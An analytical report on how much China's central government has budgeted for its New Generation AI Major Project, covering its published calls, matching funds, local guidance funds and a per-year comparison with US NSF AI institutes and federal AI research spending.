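# How much China spends on its New Generation AI Major Project, and how that compares with other state AI funding

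## The project and its published budgets

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Major Project is a Chinese central government research programme that funds AI work at universities, state institutes and companies. This work has ranged from machine learning theory to chips, hospital software and systems for diagnosing disease in pigs. The Ministry of Science and Technology opened the project to bids in 2018. A dedicated office now runs the project, which has been renamed as a National Science and Technology Major Project.

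The AI project belongs to a funding system that dates from 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, merged hundreds of overlapping research programmes into five channels. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), describes these channels. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) pays mostly for basic research. The National Key R&D Programs pay for applied research with social and economic aims. Major projects, or "megaprojects", seek breakthroughs in key technologies. Guidance funds invest state capital in companies, and a Bases and Talents Program supports research centres and recruitment. In 2016, a five-year plan for science and technology launched a new series of major projects to run until 2030, including the AI project.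 The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan followed in 2017, and the ministry has presented every budgeted call as a way to carry out that plan.

A call is a published guide that lists research tasks and invites teams to bid for them. In the 2021 round, teams had at least 50 days to submit a pre-application of about 3,000 characters, followed by a full proposal, according to a notice from the Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部, 2021). The headline sum in a guide is the central allocation (国拨经费), the total the central government plans to give the projects it picks in that call. Many tasks also require matching funds (配套经费), which the winning team must supply from companies, local governments or its own budget.

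Before comparing any Chinese sum with an American one, Colvin and colleagues check whether it is central government money, whether it is for AI, whether it is for research and development, and whether it has been spent or only announced. They rate the last of these on a scale that runs from "actual" through "estimated" and "budgeted" down to "aspirational".

### Four calls, 2.4 billion yuan

The ministry published the project's first budget in *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), roughly "2018 Application Guide for the New Generation AI Major Project". The 2020, 2021 and 2022 guides have the same title except for the year.

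| Call | Tasks | Most projects allowed | Central allocation (million yuan) | Minimum matching funds per central yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, 2018 | 16 | 39 | 870 | 1 for key technologies, 2 for chips; none stated for basic theory |
| Ministry, 2020 | 22 | 60 | 560 | 2 for key technologies and applications, 1 for chips; none stated for basic theory |
| Ministry, 2021 | 21 | 50 | 534 | 2 for hardware, software and applications, but 4 for two farming tasks; none stated for basic theory |
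| Ministry, 2022 | 16 | 53 | 472 | 2 for most tasks; none for basic theory, one AI-for-science task and a study of AI law |
| Total | 75 | 202 | 2,436 | |

The projects column adds up the maximum number of projects the ministry set for each task, and the real number is almost certainly lower. From 2020 on, the usual limit was "one to two" projects per task. The ministry would fund one project unless the two best bids scored about the same and took clearly different technical routes. In that case it would fund both for a first stage, compare their progress, and then decide how to go on.

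The central allocation shrank with every call, and by 2022 it was 46 percent below the 2018 figure. The average per task fell from 54 million yuan in 2018 to about 25 million in 2020 and 2021, then rose slightly to 30 million. Colvin and colleagues looked for a 2019 guide and could not find one, so the 2018 call may have had to cover two years. Split over 2018 and 2019, its 870 million yuan comes to 435 million a year, slightly less than any of the later calls, so the decline does not necessarily show fading interest.

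No public guide for 2023 or 2024 has turned up either, but later calls could easily have stayed behind a login. The ministry marked the 2022 guide as visible only to registered users who had logged in to its research-management system, and the copy in circulation bears Peking University's watermark. The known budgets total 2,436 million yuan, and the full amount that the government has planned for the project may well be higher.

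None of these sums is a yearly figure. Funded projects in the 2018 call were to last three to five years. If the 870 million yuan covers their full term and the ministry pays it out evenly, the call cost the central government between 174 million yuan a year (over five years) and 290 million (over three). Both conditions are assumptions. Colvin and colleagues also make the first, but they could not verify it and do not know how the ministry spaces its payments. Even if all four calls had run at the same time, each for the shortest normal term of three years, the combined rate would have been 812 million yuan a year.

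An exception in the 2022 call was the task on "foundation models", the kind that underlie today's chatbots. It offered up to eight teams one year of funding, with further support for the best of them. The winners were expected to be able to train models with more than a hundred billion parameters on clusters of Chinese chips. The ministry did not say whether the further support would come out of the 472 million yuan or be added to it.

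The sizes of individual awards are mostly unknown, but a scheme for young scientists in the same 2022 call offered 40 million yuan for up to eight projects, with a cap of 5 million each. For the other projects, the central allocation would have averaged 22 million yuan in 2018 and about 9 million in 2022 if the ministry had filled every available place. It probably left some empty, so the true averages should be higher.

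### How much of the 2018 call was for AI?

Colvin and colleagues wanted a figure for the project's AI spending that they could compare with US federal statistics. Those statistics define AI narrowly, so work that counts as AI going by the project's name may not count under them. NITRD, the US programme that coordinates and counts federal spending on computing research, divides this research into 11 categories. It classes work as AI only if the work does not mainly belong in one of the other ten, such as robotics or human-computer interaction.

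They assigned each of the 16 tasks in the 2018 call to one category based on its short description. They classified ten as AI, including tasks on new neural-network models, causal inference across different media, decision-making in games with incomplete information, and standards for neural-network processors. They classified three others as human-computer interaction, including one on keeping a human in the loop of a learning system, two as robotics, and one, on new sensing chips, as high-capability computing.

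The ministry had not published a budget for each task, so they assumed that the 16 tasks would split the call's 870 million yuan ($131 million) equally. That gives about 54 million yuan per task, or roughly 540 million yuan ($82 million) for ten tasks.

Colvin and colleagues call this a rough approximation and say they have no reason to think the ministry divided the money evenly. Designing a chip, for example, usually costs more than developing a theory. Dividing the money by the number of projects allowed, instead of by task, gives a similar result. The ten AI tasks were allowed 25 of the 39 projects, which would give them about 558 million yuan. This estimate also assumes equal shares, but for each project.

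The definition of AI affects the count more than the division does. One of the two robotics tasks was about machines that learn to grasp, align and insert parts. Many AI researchers would readily call that AI, and counting all six excluded tasks as AI brings the total back to 870 million yuan. The narrow count is right for a comparison with the American AI category, which leaves out similar work, but it is a poor measure of what China put into the project.

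The $82 million (540 million yuan) that the study lists under 2018 was for projects lasting three to five years, so it is better treated as a commitment made in 2018 than as that year's spending. Spread evenly, it comes to 108 to 180 million yuan a year.

On the other tests, the central allocation is plainly central money, and it also looks like research money, at least in 2018, when universities or government research institutes led all but two of the winning projects. The later calls leaned more towards applications. Tasks headed "innovative applications" made up 5 of the 22 in 2020, 10 of the 21 in 2021 and 6 of the 16 in 2022. The ministry wanted a company to lead three of the 2022 tasks, and one of these, on automated container ports, had a target of increasing the average amount handled by each quay crane by at least 10 percent. Much of this is still research by any normal standard.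 But the US definition of business research, which Colvin and colleagues adopt, excludes adapting an existing product to a customer's needs, and some of the application work may come close to that.

The available evidence does not show how much the project has spent. The ministry named the winners of the 2018 call without giving amounts. Colvin and colleagues therefore rate the 870 million yuan as "budgeted", two steps below "actual" on their scale. The later guides also give only planned sums.

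### Why nobody can total the matching funds

Including matching funds would make the project look bigger. The matching ratios are two to one or more on many tasks, so these funds could well exceed the central allocation. Their total can't be calculated from the published figures, because the ministry set the ratios by group of tasks but published the funding only for the call as a whole.

In the 2018 call, projects on basic theory had no matching requirement, those on key technologies had to bring at least one yuan of other funding for each yuan of central funding, and those on chips had to bring at least two. The total required would be close to zero if nearly all of the 870 million yuan went to theory, and close to 1,740 million yuan if nearly all of it went to chips. The guide doesn't include enough information to narrow that range. The same calculation for all four calls gives a required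 minimum between almost nothing and about 5.9 billion yuan.

The top of that range is implausible because it would require the two farming tasks of 2021 to take that year's whole budget. IDA's assumption that each task received an equal share gives a more plausible figure of about 3.1 billion yuan, which is more than the central allocation. This figure is only illustrative and should not be added to other totals. It also counts only the minimum contributions the rules required, and companies could put in more.

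Even a reliable total would mix different kinds of money. A company's contribution is either private or from a state-owned firm, and a city's grant is local. But if an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences draws on its own budget, the matching funds may be central money. Colvin and colleagues raise this problem with the National Key R&D Programs, and it also applies to the project. The central allocation alone is therefore a safer figure for comparing governments.

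### The calls of 2025 and 2026

The project reappeared in public notices in November 2025 under its present name. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) reported that the project's office had issued a new guide and that the city's science commission would take applications until the end of the month. The notice gives dates and eligibility rules but no budget. Another call followed in June 2026. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, set out who could lead a bid and gave a deadline of July 16. It also has no budget and refers readers to the login system for the full guide.

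There is good indirect evidence that this is the same programme, although neither notice nor the 2026 guide mentions a renaming. The words "new generation AI" have stayed, and so has the aim of holding the commanding heights of AI technology, which the ministry set in 2018 in almost the same Chinese phrase. The rules against holding too many grants at once are stronger evidence. In 2022 the ministry barred the leaders of current projects in three families from leading a new bid: National Science and Technology Major Projects, National Key R&D Programs, and the 2030 series, which then included the AI project. The equivalent rule in NYU Shanghai's notice names only the first two, as one would expect if the government had folded the 2030 series into the National Science and Technology Major Projects. The brain-science project, which also began in the 2030 series, carries the newer title too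 in a 2026 notice from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026).

The content has changed more than the name. In *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), the guide to the first batch of public projects for that year, the project's office lists six tasks, all of them about AI for scientific research:

- AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results, with up to 18 projects across nine fields
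- tools and datasets for ten disciplines, with one project each
- automatic data collection from major research facilities, with up to 10 projects
- storage for large scientific datasets, with one project
- a programming framework for Chinese-made hardware, with one project
- tools that find and repair false claims in AI-written science, with three projects in competition with one another

The 2026 call allows up to 43 projects. They run for two years, compared with three to five in most earlier calls. Every task requires at least four yuan of matching funds for each yuan from the central government, which therefore covers at most a fifth of any project's cost. Before 2026, only the two farming tasks had to meet such a ratio. The office also lists national defence among the areas where it wants wider use of AI, which the ministry's four earlier statements of the project's goals did not do.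 Comparisons with civilian budgets abroad therefore now need more care.

The office does not give a total. Multiplying 43 by the average award from an earlier call would give an unreliable estimate, because the term is now shorter and the matching requirement is higher.

The project may also have funding outside the public calls. The Chinese title refers to "public projects" (公开项目), which suggests that others are not public. Winners must build their results into larger systems, including a scientific discovery platform that belongs to an unnamed lead unit (主责单位) and a national service for scientific data. Teams on the data-collection task must connect to a central node, and the office allows them a stopgap in case the node is not ready in time. Someone is evidently building the node and the platforms, but none of the six tasks covers that work. The office may have commissioned it directly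 or included it in an earlier call, such as the one in 2025. The term "lead unit" doesn't show which, because the lead unit in the brain-science project is the NSFC, which issues open calls like any other funder. If direct commissions exist, the public calls understate the project's funding from 2025 on by an unknown amount.

### The project beside other central research money

Wang (2026) reports in the China Daily article *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* that the 2026 central budget sets aside 426.42 billion yuan ($62 billion) for science and technology, 10 percent more than the year before. Basic research gets about 116.9 billion yuan of that. All four budgeted AI calls, which the ministry spread over five years, equal 0.57 percent of the 2026 science budget. A comparison within one year is fairer and gives an even smaller share. Central science spending passed 300 billion yuan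 in 2018, according to Wang, and the 2018 call, at its fastest pace of 290 million yuan a year, was less than 0.1 percent of that.

The calls are not large by the standards of ordinary Chinese research programmes. *“先进计算与新兴软件”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南* (2023), a National Key R&D Programs guide for advanced computing and emerging software, lists 18 tasks with a central allocation of 597 million yuan, for projects of up to three years. That is more than the AI project offered in 2020, 2021 or 2022, and the field is one of dozens that the Key R&D Programs support. In the same year, the ministry planned 430 million yuan for 11 tasks on vehicles and transport systems, according to *“交通载运装备与智能交通技术”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南* (2023). That amount is not far below the whole AI call of 2022.

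The computing call also funds AI research, so some of the central government's money for AI research has not gone through the project. One of the call's tasks is a high-performance chip that must run the main Chinese deep-learning frameworks, and another is a system for drones and satellites that keeps learning while in use.

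## Local government AI funds and guidance funds

The largest sums quoted for Chinese state AI funding come from guidance funds (政府引导基金), not from research programmes like the Major Project. These funds buy shares in companies with a mix of state and outside money, and provinces and cities run most of them. When a city announces an "AI fund" of 100 billion yuan, that figure is the fund's target size, which is the total the city hopes to raise from all investors, including itself.

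### How a guidance fund works

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes how these funds are usually set up. A central, provincial or local agency creates the fund, sets a target size and contributes part of the money from its own budget. It then seeks the rest, typically 70 to 80 percent, from outside investors. The Chinese term for this outside money is "social capital" (社会资本), though it often comes from state sources. Auditors in Shandong found that the government and provincial state-owned companies had supplied 81 percent of the capital in four of the province's funds.

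Most guidance funds are limited partnerships. A general partner, which may be a professional investment firm or a state company, chooses the investments. The other partners put in money and share the gains or losses. To attract them, the government may give up part of its own return or agree to cover their losses.

The fund can buy shares in companies directly, as a Hefei city fund did with the AI company iFlytek. More often it puts money into sub-funds, which pick the companies or invest in other funds. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that 73 percent of the money from government funds went through such intermediaries. They had to trace the money through up to four layers of shareholdings to link more than 90 percent of it to companies that make goods or services.

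According to Colvin and colleagues, most guidance funds plan to last eight years and some ten, and a fund is supposed to sell its shares at the end. As of March 2018, no guidance fund had done so successfully.

### From target size to AI research

In early 2020, China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target size of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion), Luong and colleagues report. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of the target. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, found that only 26 percent of guidance funds had met their targets by 2021.

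Some of the money that funds raise sits idle. Only about a third of the funds in the database that Wei and colleagues used had made any investments, though the true share is probably higher because the database may miss some deals. China's National Audit Office spot-checked provincial venture capital funds in 2018 and found that one in six had never invested. Colvin and colleagues describe a 72 billion yuan fund set up in mid-2016. By the end of 2017, it had made only about a tenth of its planned investments and had put 88.7 percent of its money into wealth management products.

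Even money that reaches an AI company may not fund AI research, because the company can spend it on other things, such as marketing or cleaning. Calculating the research share would require financial data from every company in every fund's portfolio, and Colvin and colleagues could not find enough public data even to list the investments.

### Tianjin's 100 billion yuan

In May 2018, the city of Tianjin announced plans for AI funds of 100 billion yuan, then worth $15.7 billion. Western commentators compared this figure with US federal spending on AI research, which looked small beside it. For scale, US agencies requested about $970 million for civilian AI research in fiscal year 2020.

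The Tianjin figure is weak on all four of the questions that Colvin and colleagues ask about a Chinese sum. The city planned to raise much of the money from financial organisations in China and abroad, private enterprises and "other market players", according to Chayora's *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, a reposted newspaper article. That part would not have been Tianjin's own money, and the fund was not central government money either.

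Tianjin's fund was also not all for AI, at least as US budget statistics define the field. China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds* lists intelligent robots, hardware and software among the targets, with 30 billion yuan for smart devices and for upgrading traditional industries. Colvin and colleagues judge that the fund was mostly for robotics, which the US statistics count separately.

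It was not a research budget, because the fund would invest in companies. And Tianjin had only announced the money, not spent it.

As a rough calculation, suppose that Tianjin had raised the full 100 billion yuan, that the city had supplied the usual 20 to 30 percent, and that the fund had invested evenly over eight to ten years. The city would then have contributed 2 to 3.75 billion yuan a year, or about $0.3 to $0.6 billion. That is a lot of money for one city but a small fraction of $15.7 billion, and it would have been used to buy shares in companies, not to fund research.

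The public record does not show how much Tianjin raised. Global Trade Alert's *Municipal government releases plan promising $14bn to artificial intelligence (AI) industry* records a three-year action plan from October 2018, ending in December 2020. The $14 billion in the title is probably the same 100 billion yuan, converted at that autumn's weaker exchange rate.

Shanghai's experience suggests some caution about announced fund sizes. The city announced its own 100 billion yuan AI fund in September 2018. *Shanghai launches AI investment fund* (He, 2019) reported that the fund had 10 billion yuan when it started work a year later, with the other 90 billion still only planned.

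### How much reached AI companies?

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to estimate how much guidance funds as a whole invested in AI in 2018. They began with 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or on strategic or emerging technologies more broadly.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
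| Combined target size | None; this is the sum of the 48 announced targets | $628 billion |
| Capital raised by late 2018 | At most a third of the target, as for guidance funds in general | $209 billion |
| Capital invested in 2018 | A fifth of the capital raised | About $40 billion |
| Share invested in AI | 5 to 20 percent | $2 billion to $8 billion |

Several of these assumptions are deliberately generous. Some of the 48 funds were a few months old and had probably raised less than a third of their targets. The investment rate of a fifth per year comes from the "Big Fund", a central government chip fund that invested unusually fast. At a tenth per year, which fits a ten-year fund better, the result would be $1 billion to $4 billion. Acharya and Arnold also assumed that guidance funds were about twice as focused on AI as the government's research programmes.

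The paper presents the result as a limit on government spending, but the calculation does not exclude outside investors' money. If governments supplied the usual 20 to 30 percent, their direct share would be between $0.4 billion and $2.4 billion. State-owned companies and banks would account for some of the rest, and whether to count that as government money is partly a matter of judgment.

Colvin and colleagues use total investment in Chinese AI companies as a ceiling on what guidance funds invested in them, because the funds are only some of the investors. One data firm estimated that AI start-ups worldwide received $20 billion in 2018, and another put the Chinese share at 29 percent, which gives about $6 billion. Two other sources gave similar totals, one for 2017 and one averaged over 2017 and 2018. The top of CSET's range therefore looks too high.

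Actual investment could exceed this ceiling, because it covers venture investment in start-ups and guidance funds often prefer older companies. A Chinese financial news outlet reported in 2018 that 31 percent of guidance funds' investments were in mature companies and another 42 percent were in companies already expanding. Investments like these could be missing from the start-up totals.

Beraja and colleagues traced shareholdings and found that government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. If nearly all of that was invested in the last ten years, the average is about $18 billion a year, more than twice the top of CSET's range for 2018.

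Investment grew after 2015, but the definition of an AI company probably explains much of the gap. Beraja and colleagues searched companies' registered business descriptions for 13 terms, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found about 1.4 million AI companies in China. A supplier of factory conveyor systems could easily qualify, and all investment in it would then count as AI investment. The $184 billion is a reasonable measure of state investment in a broad digital and automation sector, but it is not comparable with the $6 billion ceiling and is even less suitable as a measure of spending on AI research.

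The same study gives an even larger figure, $912 billion, for government funds in all industries. It describes this once as money the funds had invested and once as their total capital, so the figure is not a reliable measure of spending.

### The funds of 2024 to 2026

China's central government set up its own AI fund in January 2025, a national AI industry investment fund of 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), as Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported. Cao reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that the fund will buy shares in companies working on computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and that its interests include robots and other physical AI systems.

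This fund does better than Tianjin's on the four questions because its main backing comes from the central government and it focuses on AI. But it isn't a research budget, and its size is not the amount it spends each year.

One of the two investors in the 60 billion yuan fund is the third phase of the Big Fund, which has 344 billion yuan from the Ministry of Finance, six large state banks and other state bodies, according to Zhang (2025). Adding the two totals would therefore count some of the same money twice.

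Two months later, the country's economic planning agency announced a national venture capital guidance fund. Nover reported in *China announces a state-backed AI fund* that the fund is meant to bring in $138 billion from local governments and private firms. That total covers 20 years and several technologies besides AI, so it averages $6.9 billion a year for AI and the other technologies combined.

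Shanghai has the best-documented funds among the cities. In July 2024 it launched three, for chips, biomedicine and AI. *Shanghai unveils US$13.7 billion capital injection into IC, AI, and biopharma industries* (Gao and Chen) gives the total as 1,000 billion yuan, but US$13.7 billion is only about 100 billion yuan. The 225 billion yuan it lists for AI should therefore be 22.5 billion.

The three funds invest mainly through sub-funds. In January 2026 they selected 17 new sub-funds, six of them for AI, and planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan of the sub-funds' combined 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Counting the full 22.89 billion as city fund money would overstate the funds' contribution almost fivefold.

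Shanghai seems to be moving faster than it did in 2019. Wang Yanlin (2026) reported that same month, in *Shanghai's FoF Gets New Investment With 17 Sub-Funds*, that the company behind the three funds had invested 41 billion yuan since July 2024. By the end of March, the funds' investment decisions had passed 50 billion yuan, according to GMT8 Press' *In the first quarter, the accumulated investment decisions* (2026). Both figures cover all three industries. Of the 8.2 billion yuan in decisions that quarter, 8 billion was for sub-funds, which still had to find companies to invest in.

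In February 2025, Beijing announced a 100 billion yuan fund, which Zhang describes as a response to the national push for AI-driven robots. The official who presented the national AI fund promised Shenzhen's companies more support, so they can expect money from it.

### Local research grants

Cities also pay for AI work directly, without taking shares, which is closer to how the Major Project spends its money. In 2023 Guangzhou offered 5 million yuan for each AI research project. The city's application guide lists ten topics, including a litchi-picking robot and a training simulator for surgeons, and allows at most one project per topic. The call could cost at most 50 million yuan, about a tenth of the Major Project's 2022 call. Guangzhou would drop any topic that drew fewer than three bids.

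Other cities offer more, though not always for research. In Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), Beijing promised up to 50 million yuan towards the cost of a major AI application project. It planned five "benchmark" projects and ten demonstration projects. If the limit applies to each project, the city could pay up to 750 million yuan, more than the ministry offered in any of its calls after 2018. But many of these projects use AI in schools, hospitals or government offices, and some of that work would not count as research.

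Shanghai will add 1 billion yuan a year for five years to support AI companies, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026). That is more than the 812 million yuan a year that the project's four budgeted calls could have cost together, but the Shanghai money looks more like business support than research funding.

Local research grants could add up to a large sum across China. Colvin and colleagues warn that the total is hard to work out because cities and provinces fund AI research in far less standardized ways than the central government does.

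### Do the funds matter?

Critics cite many examples of waste. Many regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies, according to Luong (2024), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. In the city of Dalian, auditors found that 11 of 15 projects backed by a sub-fund had fallen short of expectations, and 8 were in court when the fund pulled out. Acharya and Arnold add that so much state money competing for so few good companies may push up prices and drive out more skilled private investors.

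The case for the funds is that new technology companies need patient investors, and private investors often won't wait. Luong and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still think guidance funds are very likely better than the older methods of cash handouts and direct state ownership. They also found that a minority of well-run funds were raising and investing large amounts. "Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty", an opinion piece in *The Wire China*, argues that critics who point to corruption in the earlier chip funds overlook a recent change in China's approach.

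The best evidence in favour of these funds comes from Beraja and colleagues, who measured AI companies' performance by their software output. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced about three times as much software as government-backed ones. The government-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their output by around 500 percent by the end of 2023. In about 71 percent of companies with both kinds of investor, the government invested first, so private investors may have taken its choice as a good sign.

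These results suggest that the funds do not simply waste money. But fast growth is easier from a low base, and the privately backed companies still had higher total output. Software counts also don't measure the state's return on its investment, and Beraja and colleagues want more evidence on that. The funds can matter a great deal to Chinese AI companies even if their target sizes are a poor guide to what they spend.

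Tianjin's target of 100 billion yuan is 41 times the 2.4 billion yuan in the project's four published budgets. However, the target is money Tianjin hoped to raise from many investors to buy company shares, while the budgets are central government plans to pay for research. Counting only a typical government share of 20 to 30 percent lowers the ratio to between 8 and 12, assuming Tianjin met its target. A fair American counterpart to the Tianjin fund would be investment in US AI companies, most of which comes from private investors and does not appear in federal research budgets.

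## Programmes in the United States and other countries

The project's closest American counterpart is probably the National AI Research Institutes programme. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds these multi-year, university-led research centres together with other federal agencies and some companies. Like the Chinese ministry, NSF lists themes and invites teams to bid, but it also publishes the size of a typical award.

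### What an NSF institute costs

NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), a call for bids, offers each institute $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, or about $4 million a year. The award is a cooperative agreement, so NSF takes a larger part in the work than it would under an ordinary grant. Only universities and non-profit research bodies may bid, whereas the Chinese ministry wanted companies to lead some of its tasks. NSF also expects every institute to advance AI rather than only apply known techniques, so the institutes are closer to the Chinese project's basic theory tasks than to its work on container ports.

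Several partners share the cost. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, agreed to pay half the cost of two astronomy institutes, up to $20 million. The other partners in that call were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the defence department, Capital One and Intel. The partners in the previous call, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes Accelerating* (2021), included IBM and the departments of education and homeland security.

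NSF's first round, in 2020, created seven AI institutes at about $20 million each. NSF added 11 more in 2021, also at about $20 million each, and announced $140 million for another seven in 2023. The two astronomy institutes followed in 2024, for up to $40 million together. In July 2025 NSF, Capital One and Intel announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub that connects the network. Three of the five were renewals from the 2020 round. The new ones were a materials institute at Cornell and an institute for AI assistants at Brown. The rounds total about $640 million, including the partners' shares.

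They also add up to 29 institutes, which matches the count in the AI Institutes network's *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes and NSF AIVO* (2025). NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists only 22 for 2025. It omits the two new institutes and all the agricultural ones, the latter probably because the Department of Agriculture funds them. Fewer than 29 may still be running in late 2026, since the 2020 awards lasted about five years and the 2025 round renewed only three of the original seven.

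Federal agencies spent $118.5 million on the institutes in fiscal year 2023, according to NITRD, the programme that tracks federal computing research. The figure fell to $69 million in 2024, and the request for 2025 was $72.3 million. Most of the drop came from the Department of Agriculture, whose spending fell from $40 million to $8 million. The department may have paid for some multi-year awards up front.

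NSF's wider AI budget is less settled. The agency planned to spend $965 million on AI in fiscal 2025 but requested only $655 million for each of 2026 and 2027. For 2026, the administration wanted to cut the agency's whole budget by more than half. Congress refused and gave it $8.75 billion, 3 percent less than the year before, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). As of April 2026, NSF had not decided how much of that would go to AI. Any new institute money in 2027 would go to AI for science and to work that combines AI with quantum computing.

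### How NITRD counts federal AI research

NITRD began publishing a government-wide AI figure with the budget request for fiscal 2020, after a presidential order called for consistent accounting. The figure includes spending in the narrow AI category, which leaves out work that belongs mainly under another heading. It also includes the AI portion of that excluded work, such as the part of a robotics programme's budget that pays for AI research.

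Colvin and colleagues report that the AI category came to $654.4 million for fiscal 2020 and AI work under other headings to $319.1 million, for a total of $973.5 million. The total covered only civilian agencies because the government counted defence separately.

The newest figures are in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (May 2026). They include the defence department's share, which has to be subtracted before comparing them with figures for 2020.

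| Fiscal year | AI category ($ million) | AI work in other categories | Total | Total without the defence department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, requested | 654 | 319 | Civilian only | 974 |
| 2024, actual | 2,237 | 1,674 | 3,911 | 3,106 |
| 2025, estimated | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 | 3,337 |
| 2026, requested | 1,834 | 989 | 2,823 | 2,187 |

The 2026 row shows what the administration requested from Congress in 2025, and NITRD notes that agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority fields. The 2025 estimate reflects money that Congress had approved, so it is a better guide to the current level.

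US spending on civilian AI research appears to have more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, but some of that growth probably comes from wider reporting. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health alone reported $976 million of AI work under other headings, three times what all civilian agencies reported under those headings for 2020. Totals for a single agency also differ by source. NSF put its own AI funding for 2024 at $636 million, while NITRD's two amounts for NSF add up to $825 million.

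### Genesis and other new programmes

The largest recent announcement is for the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in scientific research. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies for work ranging from childhood cancer to the design of weapons components. Genesis is the American programme closest in subject to the project's 2026 call.

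The $5 billion US pledge has some of the same weaknesses as Chinese headline figures, because the announcement gives no period and no breakdown by agency. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Part of it may therefore be existing research funding under a new name, and adding it to NITRD's totals would risk counting the same dollars twice.

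The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the Department of Energy was putting more than $250 million into research awards, and that the defence department was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 funds. Companies and other partners promised more than $800 million, though some of that may be in kind rather than cash. Google's $40 million, for instance, consists of AI usage and cloud credits. GovConWire reported that, before the July announcement, the Department of Energy had committed over $320 million in December 2025 and opened a $293 million funding call in March.

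The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying $75 million, and the chip company NVIDIA $77 million, for a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for scientists. NVIDIA is in effect matching NSF's money about one to one, half the ratio required for most applied tasks in China's Major Project.

### The project and the American programmes, per year

The comparison below uses Colvin and colleagues' exchange rate of about 6.64 yuan to the dollar. It spreads the 2018 call over three to five years and divides the four budgeted calls evenly over the five years from 2018 to 2022.

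| Programme | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| One NSF institute | 4 |
| The project's 2018 call | 26 to 44 |
| The 11 NSF institutes of 2021 | 44 |
| The project's four calls, averaged over 2018–2022 | 73 |
| Federal spending on all the institutes, 2023 and 2024 | 69 to 119 |
| Federal civilian AI research, 2020 | 974 |
| Federal civilian AI research, 2025 | 3,337 |

The 2018 call therefore cost about as much per year as 7 to 11 NSF institutes. Averaged over five years, the four calls together cost about as much per year as 18 institutes, which is in the same range as the whole institutes programme. Because several calls could run at once, annual spending may have peaked higher, at up to $122 million if every project took only three years.

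Both countries also opened funding rounds in 2021. The ministry's call was worth $80 million in total, or $16 million to $27 million a year. NSF and its partners committed about $220 million to 11 institutes, or roughly $44 million a year.

The project is small compared with all US federal civilian AI research, with a five-year average equal to 7.5 percent of the 2020 total. If only the $82 million that Colvin and colleagues classed as AI is counted, the project's funding comes to $16 million to $27 million a year, or 2.5 to 4.2 percent of NITRD's AI category for 2020.

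The federal total combines spending by many agencies, while the project is only one of several Chinese programmes, so these percentages do not measure how far China was behind. The proper comparison is with an American programme of similar scope, and by that standard the project was of ordinary size.

### Matching funds, salaries and prices

The project's central budget understates the research it supports because teams also bring matching funds. A Chinese team that receives 9 million yuan of central money and must match it two to one has at least 27 million yuan to spend. NSF forbids bidders to promise voluntary contributions of their own, so an institute's $20 million is much closer to its full budget. NSF estimates that the institutes received $41 million from outside the agency in 2025. That is well below NSF's own AI spending on them in recent years, whereas the Chinese project's matching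 funds probably exceed its central allocation.

Salary rules may have a similar effect. Colvin and colleagues found that grants from the NSFC, China's main funder of basic research, cannot pay any of the lead researcher's salary, while NSF grants can cover up to two months of it a year. That is only a sixth of a year's pay, so American universities still pay most of their professors' salaries. The difference may matter more for junior researchers, because an NSF grant can pay the full salary of a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, while there are signs that a single NSFC grant cannot.

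The project is not an NSFC programme, so its pay rules may differ. China's general rules for central research grants, which the State Council revised in 2021, let teams pay students, postdoctoral researchers and staff hired for a project. Bonuses for permanent staff come out of the overheads. If the project follows these rules, its budgets leave out most of senior academics' basic pay but cover more of the junior staff than NSFC grants do.

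Market exchange rates understate what a yuan buys inside China, where wages are lower and many services are cheaper. Purchasing-power estimates for the whole economy suggest that roughly four yuan buy in China what a dollar buys in the United States. At that rate the 2018 call would be worth $44 million to $73 million a year, and the average for the four calls would rise from $73 million to $122 million. This rate probably overstates what the money buys in AI research, because advanced chips cost at least as much in China as elsewhere and the best AI engineers are highly paid.

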